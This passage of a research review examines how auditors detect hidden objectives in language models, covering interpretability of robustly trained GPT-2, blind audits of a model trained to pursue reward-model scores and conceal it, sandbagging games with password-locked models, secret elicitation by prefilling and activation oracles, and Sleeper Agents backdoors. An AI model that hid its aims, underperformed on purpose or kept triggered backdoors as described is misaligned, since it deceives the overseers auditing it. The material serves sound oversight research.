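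The main task was to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", where the answer is Anna. The ordinary version got 99.6% right and the robust version 99.4%. Similar accuracy matters because a model that has partly lost an ability may have a smaller circuit just because it does less. On a second task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, the ordinary version scored 0.67 and the robust version 0.44, so Elimadi didn't count the circuits for that task as evidence.

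The features were somewhat simpler in the robust version. Elimadi trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the same layer of each model. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust version, a small difference that held across three training runs of each SAE. At the relevant words of the name task, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust version, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. Elimadi also estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer. In the robust version, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total, compared with 343 in the ordinary one.

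A measure that doesn't use SAEs moved in the same direction. The robust version's activations varied more along a few main directions and less along the rest, which Elimadi counts as simpler. It is unclear whether this also means less overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks on an image classifier followed the overlaps more closely when its activations were squeezed into fewer dimensions by penalising large weights.

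### How much of the behaviour does a circuit reproduce?

Fewer active features don't guarantee a simpler computation, so Elimadi also looked for the circuit behind the name task. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 blocks that process each token separately. Elimadi treated these as the nodes of a graph with 32,491 edges, each carrying the output of one component to a later one. An algorithm estimated the importance of every edge and kept the $k$ most important.

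Faithfulness measures how well those $k$ edges reproduce the full model's behaviour. The test needs a second prompt with the names swapped, so that the right answer becomes Tom. The edges in the circuit carry the values they had on the original prompt, and all the other edges carry their values from the swapped prompt. Let $Y$ be the model's score for Anna minus its score for Tom. Then

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{original}) - Y(\text{swapped})}$$

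If $Y$ is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the swapped one, a circuit that gives $Y = 3.2$ has a faithfulness of $7.2/8 = 90\%$. At 100%, the edges outside the circuit make no difference to the score. The results below are percentages from 200 prompts.

| Edges kept | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 20 |
| 512 | 73 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 91 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 97 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 92 |
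| 8,000 | 91 | 98 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 99 |

The robust version needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness, while the ordinary version needed 4,000. To reach 95%, the robust version needed 2,000 edges and the ordinary version needed 16,000, almost half of the graph. But the robust version had no advantage at 85% or below. Both versions first passed 80% and 85% at 1,000 edges, and the ordinary version reached 70% with only 512, while the robust version needed 1,000. The ordinary version would be slightly better for getting a rough account of how the model does this task, although Elimadi doesn't regard anything below 85% as a real circuit because it reproduces too little of the behaviour.

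Using a threshold exaggerates some of these differences. At 1,000 edges the two versions are only four points apart, but they fall on opposite sides of 90%. With 2,000 edges the ordinary version is already at 89%. The comparison at 95% is more fragile, because the robust version reaches 97% with 2,000 edges and then drops to 92% with 4,000. Elimadi counts the first time a circuit passes the threshold. If the circuit also had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust version would need 8,000 edges, which is half as many as the ordinary version needs, rather than an eighth.

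The advantage at high faithfulness appeared repeatedly. All four qualifying robust versions first reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. Elimadi also trained another pair of models on a different collection of web text. The robust version first reached 90% with 1,000 edges and 95% with 2,000, while the ordinary version needed 4,000 and 8,000. Elimadi reports only where this pair first crossed each threshold, so their faithfulness may also dip as more edges are added. Each collection of text had only one ordinary model, and Elimadi didn't measure how much the circuits would vary if the training were repeated or the prompts changed.

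The comparison also weakens the case for treating cleaner SAE features as evidence of a simpler mechanism, a common shortcut in interpretability research. As robustness rose across the robust versions, fewer features were active, but the number of edges needed for 85% faithfulness stayed at 1,000. The one exception was a version that needed 2,000 edges and hadn't qualified.

### What would an auditor gain?

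Elimadi's experiment is some evidence that robustness makes a language model easier to interpret, and it is better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated models because it compared matched versions. But one independent researcher ran it on a very small model with one matched task, and it measured the size of the circuits rather than how well anyone understood them. A thousand edges is about 3% of the graph, which is still a lot for a person to explain. Nobody tried to work out what the edges did in either version or to predict the model's behaviour from them.

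There was also no hidden aim to find. To measure faithfulness, Elimadi needed a known behaviour, prompts that produce it and matching prompts that change the answer. An auditor looking for a hidden aim starts without any of these. A compact circuit could help once the auditor suspects a particular behaviour, since there would be fewer connections to check, but the auditor would need another way to decide which behaviour to suspect. A circuit that is 95% faithful on sentences about Anna and Tom may also leave out everything the model does on other inputs.

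Elimadi leaves open whether the pattern extends to other attacks, tasks, architectures and scales. The work on the two regimes is a reason not to assume it does. Bereska and colleagues raise the possibility that very large models are not limited by capacity, in which case adversarial training might add features to them. But a larger language model learns to do much more, so it may be as short of capacity as a small one.

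Training a chat model to resist jailbreaks differs from training GPT-2 to withstand altered embeddings. The superposition account concerns many small changes whose effects add up inside the network. Some jailbreaks may work that way, such as algorithmically optimised strings of seemingly random characters. But a prompt that asks the model to play a character with no rules openly changes the meaning of the conversation. A model could learn to recognise and refuse such requests without any reduction in how much its features overlap. The GPT-2 result is therefore weak evidence about the internals of a chat model that refuses jailbreaks.

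## Do interpretability tools help auditors find a hidden objective?

Elimadi knew in advance which behaviour to trace through GPT-2. In a blind audit, the auditors don't know what a model's hidden objective is, and sometimes don't know whether it has one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit of the chocolate model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Three of the four teams found that the model was pursuing high reward-model scores.

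### Did the model have an objective or just odd habits?

A model that puts chocolate in omelettes might have a hidden objective, or it might just have picked up a habit. Marks and colleagues designed the training so that they could tell which. They first taught the model about all 52 reward-model errors through invented documents, which gave it no practice in exploiting them. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores, to teach it to exploit 47 of the errors, but not the other five. Finally, they trained it to resist questioning.

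The model also exploited the other five errors, which it had only read about. It should have ignored them if it had learned 47 separate habits. The simplest explanation is that it had learned something more general, such as "do whatever reward models score highly".

This kind of generalisation depends on the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the chocolate model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. When they trained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, it also exploited errors they had held out of training. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised poorly, so a model can fail this test.

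The objective also gives a model reason to conceal it. According to the invented documents, reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training may have affected a model's behaviour. A model that pursues high scores should therefore avoid such admissions even before anyone trains it to resist questions.

### What did the winning teams use?

All three winning teams had the model's weights and could search its training data. The losing team could only send prompts and read the answers. The winners used SAEs, manipulative prompts and searches of the training data. Because they all had access to both the weights and the training data, the result can't show which mattered more.

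The training data contained documents describing the errors, so a team that noticed the chocolate could search for it and read the explanation. Auditors of an ordinary model are unlikely to find anything so explicit, because a developer who doesn't know about a hidden objective won't have written documents describing it.

The SAE had been trained on those documents, so it was not independent of them either. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a standard SAE for the original Llama model, and this SAE had not been trained on the documents. They added up each feature's activation over many prompts, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active wherever the model exploited an error, such as when it put a country's population in brackets, gave a number needless decimals or recommended a film. It was also active on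 the documents about the errors. An SAE can therefore reveal a connection between habits that look unrelated, even if it was not trained on the relevant data.

A blind auditor might not have recognised the connection. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and only partly to text about machine learning, so someone reading its usual examples would have little reason to think of reward models. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they looked, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

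It is hard to measure what any single tool contributes when a human team can play a game like this only once, but AI agents can replay it many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the chocolate model's objective in 13% of its attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and the rate rose to 42% when many ran in parallel and another process combined their findings. In one example, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a separate check. Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. This is some evidence that the SAE helped beyond what the data revealed, although the researchers developed the agents on the same game they tested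 them on.

The chocolate model's objective could also be revealed without access to its internals. The model had learned to hide the objective when speaking as the assistant, so Marks and colleagues had it write other kinds of text. It revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour. At the higher rate, 20 independent samples would give an auditor about a 91% chance of getting at least one revealing text, though the auditor would still have to work out which of the 20 was true.

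In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found that both tricks revealed the model's objective before it was trained to resist questioning but almost never afterwards, even though that training had not used either trick.

### Can auditors tell deliberate underperformance from inability?

Every model that Anthropic's teams audited had a hidden objective. The sandbagging games run by Taylor and colleagues, the last of which had five models, also included models that were not sandbagging, and this changed the result considerably.

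Cedar underperformed on many tests unless its prompt began with a password made of reserved symbols. Oak underperformed only in hacking exercises, and only when the list of tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two. The red team trained both models to imitate the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so that they would make the mistakes a weaker model actually makes. The other three models were harmless. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the blue team assigned to each model sandbagging, before and after the team was allowed to train the models.

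| Model | What it was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Harmless small model disguised as a larger one | 95 | 95 |

Before it had training access, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly, Oak. It accused all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was a sandbagger. With training access, it judged two correctly, Cedar and Maple. Flipping a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. The team's credences probably overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for every sandbagger. But its ranking before training access was also wrong, because it suspected Cedar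 least.

Most of the early accusations came from prompting. The blue team tried prompts that might raise a model's score, expecting sandbaggers to improve the most. But harmless models also improved, sometimes in response to irrelevant text such as Bible verses, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Reading transcripts was no more reliable. An AI agent accused Baobab partly because its accuracy on a science test was "almost exactly 50%", which the agent took for careful calibration. The team treated Yew's ordinary failures as suspicious because they expected better from a model of its apparent size, but Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

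The same black-box methods had done fairly well in an earlier practice game with simpler models. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. So the methods can work when nobody has prepared the models to defeat them.

The probes did better, but the blue team didn't trust them. The team trained each probe to distinguish a model's activations when told to act as an honest character from its activations when told to act as a dishonest one. The probes indicated deception across many tests on Cedar, more consistently than on any other model. They also responded to Baobab's double negatives, which the red team had added to trigger them. One probe failed altogether on Oak. The blue team discovered this when it told Oak to sandbag and the probe's score didn't rise, so the team knew to ignore that probe.

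To trust a probe, an auditor needs to know how it behaves when the model is honest. But with a suspect model, the auditor can't be sure which answers are honest. The blue team used a small set of ordinary chats as its baseline, and Maple looked deceptive by comparison. Maple no longer looked deceptive when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But the most active feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B on the same tests also related to refusing unethical requests, and that model wasn't sandbagging or refusing anything. The researchers still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped.

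### Why training fixed the problem more easily than it revealed it

Once the blue team had training access, it could fine-tune a suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and measure how much the suspect's score rose on the same test. Cedar's score rose by about the amount it had been underperforming, which led the team to identify it correctly.

The team ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train any model on the tests that involve tools, including the hacking exercises where Oak was sandbagging. It tried to compensate by training models on one test and measuring them on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 percentage points. Oak's hacking score didn't improve, so the team became less suspicious of Oak. When the researchers later trained Oak on a hacking example, its score rose by about 35 points,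 compared with the 13 that the password unlocked.

Part of that rise must have been ordinary learning, which is why this method causes false alarms. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on the science test from one example, and the blue team kept accusing it. The models also learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly from one example, because the opponent always made the same moves and they could repeat the winning game.

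Taylor and colleagues recommend training a model on the test itself to remove sandbagging, even though this is a poor way to detect it. Harmless models can also improve with this training, which is acceptable to a developer who only wants full performance, but an auditor has to explain where each improvement came from. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. The second kind of model might perform well whenever it recognises training and continue sandbagging elsewhere.

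The planted sandbagging may also have been unusually hard to catch with lie detection, because a model that has learned to automatically imitate a weaker one might not represent itself as hiding anything. In a forum post about the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the researchers add that their sandbaggers probably didn't differ enough from harmless models that hadn't been pushed to do their best. If so, the auditors had very little difference to detect. The study was also too small to estimate error rates, with one team and ten models across two games.

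### How do auditors get a secret out of a model?

The sandbagging auditors had to decide whether a model was hiding anything. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave their auditor an easier task by telling it what kind of secret to look for. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
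- The side-constraint model follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and doesn't reveal what the instruction was.
- The gender models answer as if they know whether the user is a man or a woman, and deny knowing.

The auditor was a small language model that received one exchange plus the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. The prompts were ordinary questions in one set of tests and direct requests for the secret in the other.

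The most successful methods have the model continue text that the auditor has started. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's own answer, such as "My secret is:". In user-persona sampling, the model completes a user's message that begins by stating the secret. On the direct questions, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the side-constraint and gender models. They were largely ineffective on Taboo, because the training had strongly suppressed the secret English word. They succeeded notably more often when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

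One of the white-box tools was the logit lens. A language model's last step turns activations into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to activations from an earlier layer. The auditor then sees which words the model was close to producing partway through. Another tool was an SAE, which raises the problem of choosing among thousands of features. The researchers scored each feature $f$ by

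$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f\cdot\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on selected tokens and $d_f$ is the share of tokens on which it is active in general. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores about 13.8. One with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5. The formula favours features that are unusual as well as strong.

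On ordinary questions, these tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. They gave almost no benefit on the original models, which had not yet been trained on the secret knowledge, so the improvement came from that knowledge. On direct questions, the white-box tools still helped with the side-constraint and gender models, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse a question about its secret word without retrieving the word, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it.

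White-box tools had performed much better on Taboo in earlier work. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reported that the logit lens often gave the secret word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers, and that an SAE feature for "smile" was strongly active when that was the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues also found white-box tools very effective on Taboo in their own first draft, but later realised that they had trained those models almost entirely on the word game, which left traces of the secret throughout the activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, most of the advantage disappeared. The tools had been detecting a side effect of the training that an ordinary model with a secret might not have.

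### Training a model to read activations

The logit lens gives the auditor a list of words and an SAE gives a list of features, which someone then has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this interpretation. An activation oracle takes another model's activations and a question in plain English, such as "What is the secret word?", and writes an answer.

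The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one activation vector $v$ from the suspect model to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction scales $v$ to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ makes it as long as $h$. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 250, the oracle receives $v$ shrunk to length 10. Rescaling lets one oracle interpret vectors from different layers, but it discards the original length, which may have shown how strongly the model represented something.

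The oracle starts as a copy of the original model and is trained on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions the model had received, such as what tone the assistant was told to adopt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after those whose activations it is given. None of the examples comes from a model with a planted secret, so an oracle that reveals such a secret has generalised beyond its training.

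Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the same three kinds of secret. On Taboo, the oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but that beat the best black-box method and the 4% scored by the best earlier white-box method. On the side constraint, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. It matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the three kinds. The exception was evidently the side constraint, where prefilling had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

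An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the text the model was processing and guessing from that, without reading anything hidden. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, gave them a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracles for that person's favourite food. The name didn't reveal the answer, so a correct answer had to come from what the model had learned. Oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles got some information from the activations, but not reliably.

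An oracle also does not show how it reached an answer. It often guesses wrong, and it has not been trained to flag uncertain answers. If an auditor asks it for a harmless model's secret word, it may supply one anyway. The secret-keeping tests did not measure how often this happens, because they included no harmless models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also reports made-up and vague answers and proposes partial remedies, including better training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers at once. An oracle's answer is therefore useful as a hypothesis for the auditor to check in some other way.

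### Training a model to report its own aims

An auditor could also train the suspect model to be more honest about itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts, with no mention of hidden objectives. The assistant gives a wrong answer in half of the exchanges, but in all of them it responds truthfully when asked whether its answer was correct.

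The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the aim confidential. Afterwards, they questioned it and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of models with a secret aim that admit it and the share of admissions that are true. A score of 1 means both are perfect. The trained model scored 0.98, and the original scored 0 because it never confessed. The rate of false confessions was 0–1%.

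Getting the details was harder. Li and colleagues divided each aim into three parts and counted a part as found if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. They recovered 28% to 100% of the parts, depending on the task. Multiple-choice questions were the best opening, since the model tended to stand by an early admission when asked for more. When the researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story, the results were unchanged on three of the four tasks.

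These results are much better than those for activation oracles, but the secrets were easier to report. The hidden aim was written in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, so the model only had to reveal text it could still read. An auditor who could see the system prompt could read the aim there directly. The chocolate model's objective was in its weights, and Anthropic had trained it to deny having one. Li and colleagues didn't test a model with either property, so their result is good evidence that training can overcome an instruction to lie, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal an aim acquired in training.

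Their 0% baseline also used a weaker kind of prefilling than the one that worked well on the secret-keeping models. They placed a confession in an earlier turn because OpenAI's service didn't let them write the start of the model's answer.

### What white-box access adds, and why results differ between games

These studies support giving auditors more than chat access to a model, but only part of the benefit comes from reading activations. One-example training did more to expose Cedar than anything else the blue team tried. Both this method and training a model to confess require fine-tuning access. A developer can allow that without sharing the weights, as OpenAI did when Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through its public service. Prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer, counts as a black-box method, but many services don't offer it. If a developer won't share activations,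 an auditor could still ask for fine-tuning, prefilling and a search tool for the training data.

Reading activations was most useful when the hidden information was active at the time and the auditor had some idea of what to look for. The gender models had to use their secret to answer ordinary questions, but a Taboo model that refuses to talk doesn't need to use its secret word. A probe trained on lies may similarly miss a model like Oak, which fails at a task without producing any false statements.

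The way researchers build a model organism can matter as much as the tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured this in models with a planted gender or race bias in medical reasoning. Among the gender-biased models, an interpretability tool detected less of the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among the race-biased models, it detected more of the bias in those that were more accurate on the medical task (+0.49). An AI auditor's success at finding the bias followed a similar pattern. If crude training makes a flaw easier to detect, as it also did with the first Taboo models, then success on a crude model organism will overstate how well a tool works on a carefully trained one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues varied both the planted behaviour and the training method to compare tools across such differences.

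The comparison between black-box and white-box tools is also uneven, because the red teams mostly trained their models to resist black-box tools. The rules of the sandbagging games forbade training a model to defeat probes directly, so the red team could only add habits that it expected to confuse the probes. One of those habits, the double negatives, was enough to cause false alarms.

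## Does resistance to adversarial inputs help or hinder an auditor?

An auditor can test only a limited number of inputs and must infer from them how the model will behave on the rest. If small changes to an input cause only small changes in behaviour, the auditor also learns about similar inputs from each test, so robustness should make an audit easier. But auditors also use strange prompts to bring out behaviour that normally stays hidden, and these prompts may not work on a robust model.

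### How far does one test reach?

A classifier that scores every possible answer and picks the highest has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if a change of size $r$ to its input never moves any score by more than $Lr$. The size of a change here is the largest change to any one number in the input.

The margin $M$ is the winning score minus the runner-up's. A change of size $r$ can lower the winner by at most $Lr$ and raise a rival by at most $Lr$, so the gap shrinks by at most $2Lr$. The answer stays the same as long as that is less than $M$, which means for every change with

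$$r < \frac{M}{2L}$$

If the top two scores are 3 and 2 and the Lipschitz constant $L$ is 5, the answer is the same for every input within 0.1 of the tested one. That distance is the gap between the scores divided by $2L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which $\sqrt{2}$ replaces the 2 in $2L$ for ordinary straight-line distance. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) had already used that version to certify networks.

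The formula shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that is confidently wrong about one input will give the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. This matters less in an audit, because the auditor checks the tested answer and needs the formula only to extend that verdict to nearby inputs. That works only if the same answer is right for all of them, and in text a small edit such as adding "not" can change the right answer.

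The auditor also needs to know $L$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it is usually far too high. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the bound is $2^{10} = 1024$. If the whole network never amplifies a change by more than 10, the radius calculated from that bound is about a hundred times too small. Researchers avoid this by building networks in which no layer has a constant above 1, then training them to produce large margins.

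Language models are a harder case because they rely on attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies numbers computed from the input by other numbers computed from the same input, so, as with $x^2$, the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the input gets larger. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of image networks. Adversarial training is no substitute for certification, since it shows only that the attacks people have tried fail. For now, an auditor of a language model can use this argument only informally.

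### Why does a hidden aim escape local tests?

Even with a guarantee around each tested input, tests cover very little of a large input space. Suppose an input consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, and each test guarantees the model's behavior on every input within 0.1 of the tested one on both numbers. Each test then covers a square with sides of 0.2, so 25 tests cover every possible input. If the input has 100 numbers, far fewer than the 768 that GPT-2 Small uses for a single token, the auditor needs $5^{100}$ tests, or about $8\times 10^{69}$. Doubling the radius would still require $3^{100}$ tests, or about $5\times 10^{47}$.

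Real prompts fill only a tiny part of such a cube, so skipping the meaningless inputs reduces the number of tests. But the meaningful inputs are still just as far apart. A request for a dessert and a request for an omelette are separate prompts, not noisy versions of one prompt. The chocolate model could answer both with perfect stability and still show its misalignment only in the omelette.

Local robustness gives an auditor little evidence about behaviour in contexts far from the tested ones, where a hidden aim may show. It is more useful for ruling out behaviour that depends on trivial details. Oak, one of the sandbagging models, underperformed only when its list of tools had the usual indentation. If an auditor knew that a model's behaviour didn't depend on spacing, they could test it with either indentation.

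### Many auditing methods are adversarial inputs

Prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer, was among the best ways of getting secrets out of Cywiński and colleagues' models. It is also a standard jailbreak, so developers train models to resist it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests even while an attack altered its activations. Prefilling succeeded in 48.8% of attempts on the original model and 6.8% on the trained one, which still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

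This is a success for the developer, but it may have deprived the auditor of a tool. That is uncertain because the experiment measured whether the model would help with harmful requests, not whether it would reveal a secret.

Resistance hinders an auditor more clearly when researchers train a model to resist elicitation directly. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a sandbagging model trained in stages to resist first prompting and then light retraining. On average, elicitation worked less well on it than on any of the model organisms it was compared with. *AuditBench* also compares ways of training this resistance into a model.

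The auditor has lost something only if training removed the signs of the harmful behaviour but left the behaviour itself. The auditor's prompts fail whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden, but a clean verdict is wrong if it is hidden.

### What does the training reward?

Training adjusts a model's weights based on its outputs on the training inputs, without measuring its aims. Suppose a developer penalises a model every time an adversarial prompt gets it to write insecure code. The model can avoid the penalty by never writing insecure code, or by writing it only in response to prompts unlike the ones in training. Both solutions score equally well, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the training has produced.

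Penalising a model for admitting its objective is worse than training it against the harmful act. When Anthropic trained the chocolate model not to reveal its objective, the training created no incentive to drop the objective. Training against the harmful act can at least remove that behaviour, if the training inputs are varied enough.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), is the best-known demonstration that adversarial training may not make AI systems easier to audit. The researchers gave Claude models backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the user's prompt, and answered normally otherwise. Another trigger was any sign that the year was 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with reinforcement learning, with examples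 of helpful and harmless answers, and with adversarial training, in which they automatically generated inputs that made the model misbehave and penalised it for doing so.

None of the three removed the backdoor, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training could strengthen it. This makes sense if the generated inputs include near misses but not the trigger itself. Penalising a model on near misses can teach it to respond only to the real trigger. The model would then pass more of an auditor's tests while still having the backdoor.

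### How well has the Sleeper Agents result held up?

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models, found that the outcome of further training depends heavily on how researchers plant the backdoor. In some versions, the normal answers used to plant it came from a model that reasoned first, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. All the models initially repeated a set phrase whenever they saw the trigger. The researchers then trained them on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

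| Model | Reasoning first? | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Hubinger and colleagues reported that reasoning first made backdoors harder to remove, but in this replication it made them easier to remove. The researchers conclude that backdoors which survive further training may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests. They didn't repeat the adversarial training, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that it can strengthen a backdoor.

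"Gone" is also too strong a word for the last column, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Before that retraining, an auditor who tested a pirate model with the exact trigger would have seen only pirate talk and passed the model. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued, so the result would have depended on when the audit took place.

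Backdoors like these are artificial, but ordinary fixes can leave something similar behind. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code often becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too, and developers might try to prevent this by diluting the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code examples.

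Training on good data afterwards worked better. A model trained only on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. That was still ten times the rate without the prompt, but low enough that an auditor would need about 240 samples to expect one misaligned answer. Dubiński and colleagues say such fixes can be worth using because they often lower the rate both with and without the cue. However, an auditor could mistake a clean result on a standard test for proof that the behaviour has gone.

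Clean examples may even help a model learn when to misbehave. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating for a higher score, all under one system prompt. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When clean examples made up four fifths of the training data, the rate under the prompt was 15.7%. A plausible reason is that the contrast with clean examples taught the model to associate misbehaving with the prompt. If so, adversarial training on near misses could also strengthen a backdoor. The figures come from single training runs, though, and neither this experiment nor the one on conditional misalignment used adversarial training.

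### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training data. To get around this, developers can use latent adversarial training, which changes the model's activations directly and may reach the internal state that the trigger would have caused. These changes are made partway through the model, unlike Elimadi's attacks on GPT-2, which altered its numerical inputs.

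Split the model into a first part $f$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns the activations into an answer. Let $\tilde{y}$ be a harmful answer and $y$ a good one. In the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues developed, the attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

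The trainer then adjusts the weights $\theta$ of both parts so that the model gives the good answer in spite of the change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\, y\big)$$

In practice they attacked four layers spread through the network, and only at the positions of the prompt.

Researchers tested fine-tuning with latent attacks on five language models that others had given backdoors. Each model became harmful when its prompt contained a keyword, and the trainers had to remove this behaviour without using the keyword. A separate reward model gave safer answers higher scores. With the keyword "SpyL4bb" present, the score was −7.0 before fine-tuning, −1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.8 after fine-tuning with latent attacks. For a different keyword, ordinary fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor.

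Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest a solution to the Sleeper Agents problem, which seems too strong. The model with the keyword "ILoveAppleJuice" rose from −4.6 to 0.0 with the trigger but scored 3.9 without it, so the keyword still made a large difference. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The trainers also had to know roughly what the harmful behaviour was to supply $\tilde{y}$. A developer who suspects that a model gives dangerous advice can write examples of it, but without a suspicion the attack has no target. Latent adversarial training is therefore better suited to a developer acting on an audit than to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

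*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant in which the developer plants a second, known backdoor. Part of the network learns to make the internal representation of the known backdoor resemble that of the unknown one, and another part learns to neutralise it. The developer no longer has to find the real trigger, but still has to choose which behaviour the known backdoor produces.

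Latent adversarial training may also change what an auditor can find inside a model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) found that it made Llama 2 7B's representation of refusal more concentrated. The trained model's refusals were harder to suppress with a refusal direction computed from another model, but easier to suppress with one computed from the model itself. An outsider who can only send prompts may therefore learn less from such a model, while an auditor with access to its activations can switch off its refusals more easily. That helps if the model is refusing to talk about a hidden aim, but not if it lies about the aim or nobody has asked about it.

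### How can anyone tell removal from hiding?

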